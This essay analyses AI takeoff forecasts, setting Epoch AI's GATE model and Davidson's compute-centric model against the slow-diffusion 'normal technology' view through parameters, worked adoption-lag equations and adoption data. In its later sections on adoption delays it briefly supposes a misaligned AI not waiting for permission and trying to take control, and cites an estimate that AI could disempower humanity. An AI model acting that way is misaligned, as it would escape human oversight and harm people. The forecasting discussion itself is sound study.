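AI workers do no research in GATE. Progress in hardware and software depends on research spending raised to the power of 0.14, so increasing the budget tenfold speeds up progress by only about 38%. AI helps improve AI mainly by making the world richer, which pays for more chips. So GATE produces a fast takeoff without the recursive self-improvement that Narayanan and Kapoor see as the main threat to their view.

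### The inputs and their ranges

These are the main inputs that a slow forecaster would change.

| Input | Default | Range | Slower direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training requirement (effective FLOP) | 3 × 10³⁶ | 10³³ to 10⁴¹ | Higher |
| FLOP gap fraction | 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.8 | Higher for a longer takeoff, lower for a later one |
| Substitution parameter, ρ | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 | Further below zero |
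| Share of the fixed factor, μ | 0 | 0 to 0.3 | Higher |
| Adjustment timescale, ordinary capital | 1 year | 0.5 to 2 years | Longer |
| Adjustment timescale, compute | 2 years | 1 to 4 years | Longer |
| Adjustment cost exponent, compute | 4 | 3 to 5 | Higher |

GATE's default training requirement is about 100 times Davidson's best guess of 10³⁶, although the two figures look close because their units differ. Davidson's effective compute is measured in terms of 2020 algorithms and GATE's in terms of 2025 algorithms. Erdil and colleagues estimate that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result about every year. At that rate, five years of progress is worth a factor of 32, which puts GATE's default at about 10³⁸ in Davidson's units.

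The gap fraction is the effective FLOP gap divided by the distance from the largest training run at the start (5 × 10²⁵ FLOP) to the training requirement. By default, the gap is 5.9 orders of magnitude and the distance is 10.8. Erdil and colleagues chose the fraction by assuming that substantial automation could begin after compute grows on current trends for another decade. They call the evidence for this choice weak.

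The default for ρ comes from a review of studies on how easily capital replaces labour across the whole economy. Those estimates correspond to values of ρ between about −1.2 and −0.15. A slow forecaster who chooses −5 is well below that range, although the estimates do not directly measure how easily one task replaces another. In their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin doubt that a single number could cover every pair of tasks. Benzell would still choose a value well below zero, because he argues that most pairs of tasks may be easy to substitute but the few that are not will hold the economy back.

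A fixed factor such as land or energy slows growth in GATE. With μ at 0.3, doubling every other input multiplies output by about 1.6 instead of 2. But output can keep growing however scarce the fixed factor becomes relative to the other inputs, so a forecaster who thinks that land or energy will eventually stop growth would have to change the equation.

Adjustment costs have a stronger slowing effect, at least for chips. Under the default settings, buyers who add as many chips in one year as already exist pay 10 times the normal price. At the slow end of both compute ranges, they pay about 156 times as much as normal. Both multiples are calculated from GATE's cost formula. The two-year default timescale reflects how long it takes to build a chip factory and start production.

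The same formula penalizes rapid investment in ordinary capital far less. Doubling the world's buildings and machinery within a year costs 1.5 times the normal price by default and twice the normal price at the slow end, which seems a mild penalty. GATE also treats all ordinary capital as alike, so nobody has to scrap a factory designed for people before using one designed for robots. At GATE's default rate of wear, 6.5% a year, half of today's equipment would take more than ten years to wear out. In Paul David's account of electrification, the delay came largely from waiting for new factory designs to replace old ones, and no adjustment timescale in GATE represents that wait.

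The ranges are partly judgements about the world and partly limits of the software. Erdil and colleagues warn that values of ρ too far below zero, or too close to it, can make the solver unstable. Automation jumps if the gap is too small and can stagnate if it is too large. They therefore tell users to keep ρ, η and the gap inside the recommended ranges. In the playground's documentation, Epoch AI suggests changing the inputs slightly to check whether a surprising result holds. So a value outside GATE's range may be plausible even if the solver can't find a reliable answer for it.

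### How far human tasks hold back output

The first section's example of a bottleneck kept people in their old tasks while machines took over the rest. By default, GATE lets displaced workers move freely to the tasks AI can't do. If AI labour is unlimited on a share *x* of tasks, and everyone moves to the remaining 1 − *x*, each remaining task gets 1/(1 − *x*) times as many people as before. Putting this into the equation for *W* gives

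*W after automation ÷ W before = (1 − x)^−(1 + 1/|ρ|)*

If AI takes over half of all tasks and ρ is −5, the tightest bottleneck in the range, combined work rises by a factor of about 2.3. With capital fixed and α at 0.35, output rises by a factor of 2.3^0.65, or about 1.7. The growth rate depends on how long the automation takes. The figures in the table are calculated from the formula, not from runs of GATE.

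| ρ | Output after AI takes half of tasks | Yearly growth over 5 years | Yearly growth over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 14.9 times | 72% | 9.4% |
| −0.65 | 3.1 times | 26% | 3.9% |
| −5 | 1.7 times | 11% | 1.8% |

Moving ρ from its default to the end of its range cuts growth over five years from 26% to 11%. Spreading the same automation over 30 years at the default ρ cuts that growth to 3.9%. The pace of automation therefore matters more than ρ, unless ρ is close to zero.

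No value of ρ can give slow growth if AI takes over half of all tasks in five years and displaced workers quickly find other work. Even if tasks could not substitute for each other at all, doubling the number of people on each remaining task would double the combined work. Output would then rise by a factor of about 1.57, which is more than 9% a year over five years.

Both columns assume fixed capital, which is more realistic for five years than for 30. If investors expanded capital in step with output, output would rise by the full factor of 2.3 when ρ is −5, or about 2.8% a year over 30 years. That is close to the recent growth of the world economy, and ordinary productivity growth would add to it. This rate could still fit a gradual forecast, but by a smaller margin than 1.8%.

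Keeping displaced workers out of other tasks has a much larger effect. In GATE's "no reallocation" setting, people whose task is automated never work at anything else. With ρ at −5, automating half of all tasks then raises output by only 9%, or 1.8% a year over five years. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect displaced workers to find new work, so GATE's default, which allows reallocation, fits their view better. Erdil and colleagues see the two settings as extremes and hope to model cases in between by adding retraining and job search.

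### How soon automation begins

The pace of automation in GATE depends on how fast effective compute grows and how much of it each new task requires. By default, new tasks become possible at about 4 × 10³⁰ effective FLOP, more than 70,000 times the largest training run at the start. Longer thinking supplies a factor of about 300, so the training run itself needs only about 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

GATE assumes that 10²⁸ FLOP a year of computation is available for running AI at the start of 2025. If the planner put all of it into training, AI could begin taking over new tasks after about 14 months without any new chips. The planner would not stop all other uses of AI, and the first of these tasks would take a lot of computation to run, but the calculation helps explain why growth takes off so early in the default run. Real developers would have to pool computing that many companies own and use for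 other things.

At the slow end, a requirement of 10⁴¹ FLOP with a gap fraction of 0.8 gives a gap of about 12 orders of magnitude. Erdil and colleagues put the current trend in compute at about five orders of magnitude a decade. At that rate, crossing the default gap would take about 12 years and crossing the widest gap about 24. With the widest gap, automation would also begin almost at once, because the gap's lower end is only about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP before any allowance for longer thinking. Lowering the fraction to 0.4 would raise the requirement for the first new tasks to about 8 × 10³⁴ FLOP, so automation would begin much later and then finish faster. As in Davidson's model, a forecaster who expects slow diffusion can't get a takeoff that is both long and late unless the requirement rises as well.

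GATE's published ranges allow automation to take more than two decades if compute keeps growing at its current rate. But the user can't set that rate directly. The model's planner chooses it and has good reasons to choose a faster one.

### The published runs

In the default run, world output grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, call this extremely unlikely, although both worked on GATE. Their results show growth above 20% a year when AI can do only about 30% of tasks, while explosive growth requires AI to do close to 50% to 70% of them. They had expected GATE to produce explosive growth eventually, but not so long before full automation.

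They then switched on three optional additions that might slow the economy down.

- The research wedge makes the planner underestimate how much research achieves, because companies capture only part of the benefit of what they discover. Potlogea and Ho set the wedge at 10, so the planner acts as if research spending were a tenth as effective.
- Investor uncertainty gives the planner a 50% belief that automation will stop at 30% of tasks and a 50% belief that it can reach 100%.
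- The third addition is the "no reallocation" setting.

With all three together, growth still reaches 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho compare this with the fastest years of the East Asian economies in the twentieth century. Growth becomes explosive around full automation.

This result is weaker evidence against a slow forecast than it first appears. Once AI passes 30% of tasks, the planner can rule out automation stopping there, so it becomes certain of full automation and invests accordingly. Real investors who had seen AI take over 40% of tasks might well doubt that it could do the rest, especially the physical and highly regulated parts. GATE has no setting for a planner who expects full automation and turns out to be wrong, because its true automation function always reaches 100%.

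The wedge has a limited effect for a different reason. Progress in GATE responds so weakly to research spending that a tenfold cut in the budget would slow it by only about 28%. The wedge doesn't apply to chip purchases, and computing can only build up faster through those. Only the third addition acts on the bottleneck, and it requires displaced workers to remain idle permanently.

Potlogea and Ho left the other inputs at their defaults, so they did not combine the three additions with a high requirement or a very negative ρ. Benzell and Fradkin tried some slower values in the playground. When they lowered the gap fraction from 0.55 to 0.4, the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. Benzell still got growth of about 10% in 2030 with the most pessimistic inputs the playground would allow. He did not list all his settings, and it isn't obvious which end of the gap fraction's range is pessimistic.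 He complained that the playground should at least allow a run with no takeoff.

Both economists put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at roughly one in a thousand, and reading the paper barely changed their minds. Benzell points out that a world average this high would require large gains almost everywhere, including for people who mine ore by hand. He suggests that perhaps a quarter of work could in theory be automated without new physical equipment. To exceed 20% growth, firms would have to automate nearly all of that work within two years, before new investment had time to help. GATE can still produce this growth because its AI workers need only computation, even for physical tasks.

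### Twenty-five trillion dollars

GATE also makes a prediction for 2025, which is already over. Potlogea and Ho report that the planner's optimal investment in AI for that year is about $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. That is 125 times the roughly $200 billion that Erdil and colleagues estimate AI companies invested in compute in 2024. Even if actual spending tripled in 2025, the planner's figure would still be more than 40 times as large. GATE's growth path is just as far from actual growth, since Erdil and colleagues themselves assumed growth of about 3% to estimate the size of the world economy in 2024.

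Potlogea and Ho explain the planner's choice by how much full automation would be worth. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI capture much of this. If AI captured all of it, reaching full automation six months sooner would be worth about $25 trillion before discounting. Potlogea and Ho take the result as at least some evidence that actual investors are spending far too little.

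Potlogea and Ho also list reasons why investors might hold back. A company may capture only a small part of the benefits, but in GATE the research wedge barely changes the 2025 figure. The wedge and investor uncertainty together reduce it from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still around $16 trillion. Investors may expect regulation to block adoption or governments to tax away unusually high profits. They may not know what it will cost to automate physical tasks. They may dislike unfamiliar risks, copy one another, or assume the future will resemble the past. GATE may also be wrong in ways investors can see. Potlogea and Ho can't say which of these explains most of the difference.

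Slow adoption would be another reason for low investment. At GATE's 5% discount rate, a dollar received in 30 years is worth about 23 cents today. If firms needed decades to make use of what AI could do, the same capabilities would justify much less spending now. We would therefore expect low investment if the normal-technology view were correct, but also if investors were short-sighted.

A user could raise η, the parameter for how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. In a world twice as rich, an extra dollar is worth about 37% as much as today when η is 1.45, and less than 2% as much when η is 6, the top of the range. At 6, the planner would have little reason to make sacrifices for a much richer future. Potlogea and Ho report no run with η at 6, and extreme values can cause problems for the solver.

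Benzell suggests a simpler change, letting the user set the saving rate directly, which he says he recommended to Besiroglu a year before the paper came out. Saving depends on savers' ages, government deficits and who receives the income, and a model with a single planner leaves these out. Someone who expects slow diffusion could then set spending to match what companies actually do.

GATE's cost formula gives a rough estimate of the difference this would make. If all the money goes to chips and adjustment costs are at their default, spending $25 trillion in the first year adds about 5.4 times the existing stock of chips, while spending $200 billion adds about 1.3 times. Spending 125 times as much buys only about four times as many chips because the price rises so steeply. The planner still spends the larger amount because the gains are so large.

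If spending stays at $200 billion a year and adjustment costs for chips are at the slow end of their ranges, the stock of chips grows by about 28% a year after accounting for wear, and better hardware roughly sustains that growth on a constant budget. Software improves by about 70% a year at first. Together, chips and software add roughly 0.4 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year. Crossing the widest gap in GATE's range, about 12 orders of magnitude, would then take about 30 years, or longer once software improvement slows.

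This simple arithmetic leaves out a good deal, including the extra computing that developers could move into training. It also assumes constant spending, a strong assumption given commitments such as OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project. But it shows that GATE's technological inputs can spread automation over decades while staying within their published ranges. Getting this result requires replacing the planner, which means changing an equation. Even then, the result would match only part of the slow-diffusion forecast, because AI would still take over tasks about as soon as it could do them.

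### What the reviewers would change

Epoch AI asked outside researchers to comment on GATE and published some of their reviews. In one, the economist Ben Golub recommends publication and praises the treatment of bottlenecks, which he says many technology leaders ignore. His main concern is that ρ stays constant. AI that now does routine work for experienced professionals might later supervise or replace them, so the relationship between human and AI work could change completely during the decades that GATE covers. Golub thinks many of the model's qualitative predictions might not hold if ρ changed over time or differed across the economy.

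This criticism doesn't favour either side. A slow forecaster might expect the bottleneck to tighten as AI uses up the tasks that are easy to separate from human judgement. A fast forecaster might expect it to loosen as firms reorganise around AI, which was Mounk's reply to Narayanan. With a constant ρ, a user can make human tasks more or less of a bottleneck but can't represent either change.

Golub also wants GATE to include taxes and subsidies, so that users can study how policy changes the path of investment. He questions the assumption that the world does too little AI research. Discoveries benefit people who did not fund them, but AI could also help someone build a biological weapon or destabilise a government, and companies would not bear all of the harm. A planner who took these risks into account might choose to go more slowly. He also asks for a fuller discussion of the new tasks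 that AI might create, which GATE's fixed list of tasks leaves out.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes the opposite criticism in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*. He expects a much faster takeoff than GATE gives, even in the preset scenario that uses 95th-percentile values, and he suspects that no choice of inputs would reproduce his forecast. In his view, GATE in effect leaves out AI that works faster or better than any human, which might speed up research or find new ways to make chips. He spent about three hours on the review, had technical trouble with the playground and was not sure that he had understood every assumption.

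Potlogea and Ho partly confirm this. GATE can produce a rapid jump in software only if the economy is also growing at an absurd rate, above 1,000% a year. It therefore cannot represent a scenario in which AI improves itself in a few data centres while the rest of the economy carries on as usual. Greenblatt thinks that AI could get far ahead of the economy because it improves itself, and the slow forecasters think that it could do so because the economy adopts it slowly. GATE keeps AI and the economy closely tied, which is a problem for both views.

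Potlogea and Ho regard criticism from both sides as a reason to take the results seriously. This is a weak reason, because a model can be wrong in two directions at once. Their better argument is that growth sped up under a wide range of settings. The runs undermine the claim that bottlenecks between tasks are enough to rule out a large acceleration. But every run assumes a planner with no rivals and AI that is deployed without delay, so their agreement does little to test those two assumptions.

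Potlogea and Ho raise the most serious difficulty for forecasters who expect slow diffusion when they discuss their own additions to the model. They write that the more bottlenecks they add to lower the model's growth, the more they wonder whether they are forcing it to give "a particular desired outcome". They kept the three additions optional for this reason. If a user keeps adding frictions until growth falls to 2%, the result is not evidence that growth will be 2%.

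Leaving a friction out, however, amounts to choosing a value of zero for it, and Potlogea and Ho do not believe the 23% growth that results. The evidence for a friction should come from somewhere other than the forecast it supports. GATE's adjustment costs for chips meet this standard reasonably well, because their timescale comes from records of 635 factory construction projects. A delay in adoption would meet it equally well if its length came from measurements of how long firms took to adopt earlier technologies, but not if someone chose the length to make growth look normal.

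## Adding a delay between what AI can do and what is adopted

Neither Davidson's model nor GATE has a variable for the share of tasks that firms have handed over to AI. Both calculate AI's output directly from what it can do. To represent slow diffusion, a modeller has to separate what AI can do from what firms use it to do, which takes only one extra equation. It is harder to decide how long the delay between them should be and which activities it should affect.

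### How the models treat deployment

Under Davidson's definition, AI can "readily" do a task if a firm that prioritized the necessary changes could make them within a year. Most firms have other priorities, so adoption may take much longer. Davidson leaves out this extra delay, so in his model AI takes over a task as soon as it can readily do it and there are enough chips to run it.

Davidson's model leaves out adoption lags, which has a large effect on its growth figures. In his Monte Carlo analysis, the median doubling time for world output is 8.4 years when full automation is five years away, 2.4 years when it is two years away, and 0.7 years when it is one year away. A doubling time of 2.4 years means growth of about 33% a year. Davidson says the missing lags are a strong reason to think these growth rates are too high.

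Davidson therefore distinguishes the capability takeoff, which his model describes, from the impact takeoff, which it does not. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guesses that AI will go from being able to do 20% of tasks to all of them in about 3 years. If AI is aligned, meaning that it does what people intend, he expects firms to take about 10 years to go from using it for 20% of tasks to using it for more than 95%, though he says he is not confident in this estimate. He expects adoption to take longer because new technologies usually take decades to have a noticeable effect on growth, and because workers and organisations that AI is about to replace will try to block it. He also expects people to hesitate to hand over nearly all decisions, even with strong evidence that the AI is safe, and asks readers to imagine the resistance to letting AI run the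 government.

Davidson and the normal-technology view agree that adoption will trail capability, but differ on whether adoption will take about ten years or several decades.

Davidson also makes a smaller correction. He expects takeoff to take about 30% longer than his simulations suggest, because AI developers will need time to start using AI in their own research, displaced workers will need time to find new roles, and someone has to gather training data. This would lengthen the median takeoff from 2.9 years to about 3.8. Both figures measure the takeoff in AI capabilities, and the correction does not cover slow adoption in the rest of the economy.

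GATE's planner can use AI on any task that AI is able to do. A shortage of computing power may limit that use, but firms don't have to learn or reorganise first. In Potlogea and Ho's results relating growth to the share of tasks automated, "full automation" means that AI can do every task, whether or not it is doing them all. They also acknowledge the criticism that GATE does not explicitly model diffusion.

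### The smallest extension

Let *f* be the share of tasks that AI could do and *a* the share that it actually does. The simplest link between them is

*da/dt = k (f − a)*

Here *k* is the speed of adoption. Firms close the gap between *f* and *a* at a rate proportional to its size. The model's existing automation function supplies *f*, and the production function uses *a* in place of *f*. As *k* becomes extremely large, *a* approaches *f*, so the published models are a special case in which adoption is instantaneous.

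If *f* stays fixed and *k* is 0.05, half of the gap between *f* and *a* closes in about 14 years (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by *k*), and 90% closes in about 46 years. If *f* instead rises steadily for a long time, *a* eventually follows the same path about 20 years later. The length of the impact takeoff therefore depends largely on whichever is slower, the rise in *f* or adoption.

Davidson's definition of *f* already treats slow rebuilding as missing capability, so adding this equation to his model with a long delay would count the rebuilding twice. To avoid this, a modeller could keep his definition and use *k* only for the difference between the necessary delay and the actual one. Alternatively, the modeller could redefine *f* to include everything AI could do after any amount of reorganisation. AI would then reach 20% of tasks with less effective compute, and the effective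 FLOP gap would be wider.

### A fast takeoff in capability, followed slowly

Suppose that *f* rises in a straight line from 20% to 100% over three years, close to Davidson's median, and that AI is actually doing 2% of tasks at the start. The equation then gives the adopted shares in the table below. The results here and in the rest of this example come from arithmetic, not from running either model.

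The table also includes an S-shaped curve, which is the more usual picture of how technologies spread:

*da/dt = r · a · (f − a)*

In this version, the pace of adoption also depends on how much adoption has already happened. It starts slowly because there are few users to learn from, speeds up, and slows again as the remaining tasks run out. With *r* at 0.29, the S-curve reaches 50% a little under 15 years from the start, at the same time as the simple equation with *k* at 0.05.

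| Years from start | AI could do | AI does, *k* = 0.05 | AI does, S-curve | AI does, *k* = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 100% | 10% | 3% | 38% |
| 5 | 100% | 19% | 6% | 65% |
| 10 | 100% | 37% | 21% | 91% |
| 20 | 100% | 62% | 83% | over 99% |
| 30 | 100% | 77% | 99% | nearly 100% |

The last column matches Davidson's guess that deployment will take about 10 years to go from 20% to 95% of tasks. With *k* at 0.05, the same increase takes about 55 years. The model can therefore combine a three-year capability takeoff with an impact takeoff of about 50 years.

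To see what this does to growth, we can put the adopted share into GATE's formula for how far human tasks hold back output. Once AI can do everything, the share of tasks left to people shrinks by the same proportion every year, and output grows at a constant rate:

*growth rate = k × 0.65 × (1 + 1/|ρ|)*

The assumptions are the same as in the previous section, including fixed capital. The table converts the result to yearly growth.

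| *k* | Half of the gap closes in | From 20% to 95% of tasks | Growth if ρ is −0.65 | Growth if ρ is −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 35 years | 139 years | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| 0.05 | 14 years | 55 years | 8.6% | 4.0% |
| 0.28 | 2.5 years | 10 years | 59% | 24% |

The delay can therefore keep growth far below 30% even if AI becomes able to do every task within three years, which tightening the bottleneck alone could not do. With GATE's default ρ, growth passes 30% only if *k* is above about 0.16, which means half of the gap closes in less than about four and a half years.

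But a 14-year half-life is too short for a forecast that resembles electricity or the internet. It would add 4% to 9% a year to ordinary productivity growth, which would be a dramatic change for the world economy. If investors expanded capital in step with output, the range would be about 6% to 13.5%. A forecaster who expects slow diffusion but accepts a three-year capability takeoff needs a *k* of about 0.02 or a tighter limit elsewhere in the model.

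The shape of the curve also matters. On the S-curve, growth rises with adoption. With ρ at −0.65, growth passes 30% in about year 15, when AI is doing roughly 55% of tasks. With ρ at −5, it levels off at about 25%. Of the two paths that meet at 50%, the S-curve is slower for the first ten years, but only it can end in explosive growth. Seeing only 6% adoption in year 5 could easily lead someone to the wrong conclusion about year 15.

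### Which activities have to wait

The equation could apply to the whole economy except AI developers and chip makers. Research would then depend on *f*, as it does now, while the output of goods and services would depend on *a*. Capability would still rise quickly. In Davidson's model, automation adds little to training budgets until AI does nearly half of all tasks, so delaying automation's economic effects would remove only part of the acceleration.

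This version fits Narayanan and Kapoor's fallback position, that their argument holds however fast AI methods improve, because it produces slow economic effects and a large gap between capability and use. It does not fit their separate prediction that humans will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, because delaying adoption does not stop AI from becoming better than people at those jobs.

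Slow adoption would not necessarily give a long warning of danger either. Davidson expects deployment lags to shorten the time between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to world output and AI being able to kill everyone. He thinks the dangerous AI could even come first. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he gives about a 15% chance that AI will be able to disempower humanity while it is still adding less than $3 trillion a year, equivalent to automating about 6% of cognitive tasks. That figure excludes AI's work in AI research.

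Alternatively, the delay could also cover AI research and chip production, which would slow capability. In published runs of the Full Takeoff Model with Davidson's best guesses, takeoff lasts 5 years with automation and 12 years without it. Switching automation off is equivalent to an infinite delay in using AI for research and production, so no finite delay could stretch the capability takeoff beyond 12 years.

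A more moderate delay would slow progress less. Davidson estimates that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would make progress about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40% about 1.8 times as fast. If AI could do 40% of these tasks but slow adoption held it to 20%, progress would be about 28% slower than without the delay.

He expects delays here to be short in any case. AI research and chip making don't deal directly with customers, so he expects less regulation and less trouble from people who distrust AI. AI companies also have a strong reason to use AI that speeds up their own work. Narayanan and Kapoor do not seem to disagree about this part of the economy. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay says that AI development already relies heavily on AI, and they expect AI's role in that work to grow gradually.

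Slow adoption could affect capability more strongly by reducing investment in AI. In Davidson's model, investment speeds up once AI could readily do 6% of tasks. A modeller could delay this speed-up until AI was actually doing 6%. If AI could do 20% of tasks and was doing 2%, reaching 6% would take about five years with a *k* of 0.05, or somewhat less if *f* was still rising.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes how such a link might work. Companies could in theory increase their computing power by several orders of magnitude, but this would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and the returns are uncertain. Investors are therefore likely to pay for a smaller expansion and see how much the products earn before deciding whether to pay for another. Larger projects also take longer to produce something to sell, which slows the cycle further. If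 customers adopt products slowly, there is less revenue to justify each new expansion.

In Davidson's toy model, takeoff lasts about 7.5 years with his best-guess gap. With the same gap, it would last about 13 years if spending on chips stopped growing and developers could not afford to use a larger share of the world's chips. Cuts to research budgets would lengthen it further. Even so, a revenue shortage would have to be severe and prolonged to stretch a capability takeoff from several years to several decades.

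AI companies might also keep their best systems for their own research. A company that expects AI to speed up its progress has less reason to put effort into selling it to other firms. Davidson points out that this incentive would change once research stopped yielding such rapid improvements. Companies might then deploy far more capable AI all at once. Its effects could arrive extremely quickly after years in which little seemed to happen, a pattern that no constant *k* can represent.

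### Would better AI shorten the delay?

A constant *k* also implies that highly capable AI spreads no faster than mediocre AI, which Davidson doubts. Firms may take longer to adopt weak AI because they have to do more work to use it. Better AI could bring the actual delay down towards the necessary one, and superhuman AI might help people overcome barriers such as regulation. His example is an aligned AI that persuades regulators, in good faith, to allow wider use so that it can cure diseases. A misaligned AI might not wait for permission, and its impact could jump when it tried to take control.

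If *k* in the worked example stayed at 0.05 for the first three years and then rose to 0.28, AI would do half of all tasks after about 5 years instead of 15, and 95% after about 13 years instead of 61. A slow impact takeoff therefore requires *k* to stay low after AI becomes very capable.

Narayanan and Kapoor think it will. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that many of the limits on AI are outside the technology, so better technical design cannot remove them. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the consequences of failing to modernise it are now obvious. They add that earlier technology has already sped up much of the work AI is good at, and that regulation or some other outside constraint is often what still slows a process down.

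The economist Tyler Cowen makes a similar argument in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), though he says he is optimistic about AI's capabilities. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new medicines would still depend on how quickly the US Food and Drug Administration approved them. Cowen expects such human bottlenecks to become more important as AI gets better. He argues that when a person and an AI have to work together, much of the AI's extra intelligence is wasted because the person limits what the two can achieve.

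These are good reasons to doubt that intelligence alone will speed up adoption everywhere. They apply less to AI that helps with the approval process, for instance by running better trials or preparing the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. But Davidson's regulator might have good reasons to agree, so this prediction doesn't rule out his example.

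People can also shorten the delay by working directly on adoption. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the farm-machinery maker John Deere, where they work with farmers on uses like advice about applying pesticides. The guide accepts that instant online access has removed one step in diffusion and probably made the whole process slightly faster.

Cowen gives a reason why average adoption might instead slow over time. Less productive sectors tend to take up a growing share of the economy, and many are part of government or depend on public money. He expects them to be slow to adopt AI or use it well. As AI makes other sectors more efficient, the slow ones will matter more.

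In a related effect, the average *k* can fall even if no sector changes its behaviour. Suppose AI can do every task but does none yet, and half of all tasks are in sectors where *k* is 0.28 and half are in sectors where it is 0.02. The average *k* begins at 0.15. After ten years, AI does about 56% of tasks, and the average *k* for the rest has fallen to about 0.04 because nearly all of them are in the slow sectors. A forecaster who assumed that *k* stayed at 0.15 would expect adoption to be 95% complete after about 20 years, but it would be only about 66% complete.

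So a realistic model would probably need a different *k* for each sector, and perhaps each *k* would have to change with the quality of AI. This is still a fairly ordinary extension, because someone could in principle measure the added numbers.

### What past technologies suggest

The usual evidence for a long delay is electrification, which took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity. *k* is about 0.017 if we assume that 40 years closes half of the gap, and about 0.058 if we assume it closes 90%. In the example above, the low value would give growth of about 1.4% to 2.9% a year, close to the normal-technology forecast, and the high value would give about 5% to 10%.

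So the history of electricity can support a value of *k* that reproduces the slow forecast, but it can also support a value three times as high. It may also exaggerate the delay, because engineers developed better equipment during those 40 years, which increased what electricity could do for a factory. Part of the wait was therefore for *f* to rise. Cowen expects AI to spread faster than electricity did.

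The history of the internet suggests that adoption and output need separate measures. Narayanan notes in his slides that most knowledge work now passes through the internet, which took a few decades and would have sounded crazy at the beginning. Some professions lost most of their work, but the effect on productivity was small. He predicts that most knowledge work will also come to pass through generative AI.

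In that case, *a* as measured by a survey of AI use could approach 100% without producing anything like the growth in the tables above, because *a* in the equation is the share of tasks that AI does in place of people. A lawyer who uses AI to search for cases is still doing the lawyer's job. The guide adds that competition can absorb the benefit in fields such as legal services and scientific research. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write longer and better arguments, adoption rises, but the dispute may not become cheaper or fairer.

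### Why current figures can't settle the speed

Early use of generative AI looks fast by historical standards. A survey cited by Narayanan and Kapoor found that 40% of US adults were using it within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% who had adopted personal computers within three years. If everyone eventually adopted both, the simple equation would give a *k* of about 0.26 for generative AI and 0.07 for computers. But personal computers were expensive, and ownership is a poor measure of how much people used them. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption of generative AI might prove much slower than that of computers if we measured it differently.

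Hours of use are a better measure, and AI assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours in that survey. To turn this into a value of *k*, we also need to know how much of the work AI could have done. For the table, we assume that use began at zero and that capability stayed constant for two years. We also count every assisted hour as an hour of work AI has taken over, which overstates AI's share of the work.

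| Share of work AI could do | *k* if AI assisted 0.5% of hours | *k* if AI assisted 3.5% of hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.013 | 0.096 |
| 100% | 0.0025 | 0.018 |

The same survey is consistent with a half-life of just over one year or of more than 270 years. Limited use can mean that firms are slow to adopt AI, or that AI could not yet do much of their work. The bottom row only shows the extreme, since nobody thinks that AI could do all work in 2024. But the middle and top rows differ by a factor of four to six, and the uncertainty in hours adds another factor of seven or more.

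Davidson took low use as evidence of low capability. In 2023, he estimated that AI was earning less than $100 billion a year and concluded that it could not readily automate even 1% of tasks, because doing so would have been worth about $500 billion. This is reasonable if firms adopt profitable technology quickly. If they take decades, AI might have been capable of much more than he inferred from its revenue, and the capability takeoff would start sooner than he thought. A forecaster who adds a long delay to the model therefore shouldn't keep this estimate of current capability, which assumes a short delay.

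Figures for a single profession have the same problem. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. But Narayanan shows an official projection in which radiology grows for decades. He says this growth doesn't seem to come from any particular ability that radiologists have and AI lacks, and suggests that a job may be more than a collection of tasks. One forecaster could record radiology as high capability with slow adoption, while another could say that AI still can't do the whole job.

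Doctors' use of AI also shows how much the speed of adoption depends on the task. According to an American Medical Association survey described in the guide, a majority of doctors use AI, but this includes transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. If all doctors would eventually do so, that increase implies a *k* of about 0.011 and a half-life of about 60 years. A change of one percentage point is a weak basis for this estimate, though, and *k* for dictation would presumably be much higher.

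The first users may not be typical of later ones either. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but according to the guide, it apparently had only about 200 million a year later. A curve fitted to the first two months would have greatly overestimated later growth. Early data can also lead to underestimates, as with the S-curve, or when a product change speeds up adoption, as one did for ChatGPT's thinking models.

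Narayanan and Kapoor cite the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that, as of May 2026, economic growth had been average, US unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI. We would expect this if *k* were small, if we were early on an S-curve, or if AI could still do only a small share of most jobs. The figures are evidence against forecasts of rapid disruption by that date, but we can't use them to distinguish between forecasts that differ mainly in what happens next.

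To estimate *k*, researchers would need to measure *f* separately from *a*. Narayanan and Kapoor's Holistic Agent Leaderboard currently tests AI agents on benchmarks, and they plan to develop it to detect when agents become capable of transformative effects in particular fields. This could provide evidence about *f* that does not depend on how many people use AI. Researchers would then have to follow the same tasks for several years, recording how much of the work AI did and whether output changed.

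## Economic models that already give small effects

A forecaster can get a small economic effect without modelling any delay by choosing in advance how many tasks AI will take over and how much money this will save. The best-known estimate of this kind, from Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), is that AI will raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66% over ten years.

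That is less than 0.07% a year. US productivity has grown by about 2% a year since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, so AI would raise that rate by roughly a thirtieth.

### How the estimate works

Acemoglu relies on a result called Hulten's theorem. If some of the tasks in an economy become slightly cheaper to do, then

*productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks*

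He fills in the formula from earlier research on what AI can do and how much time it saves.

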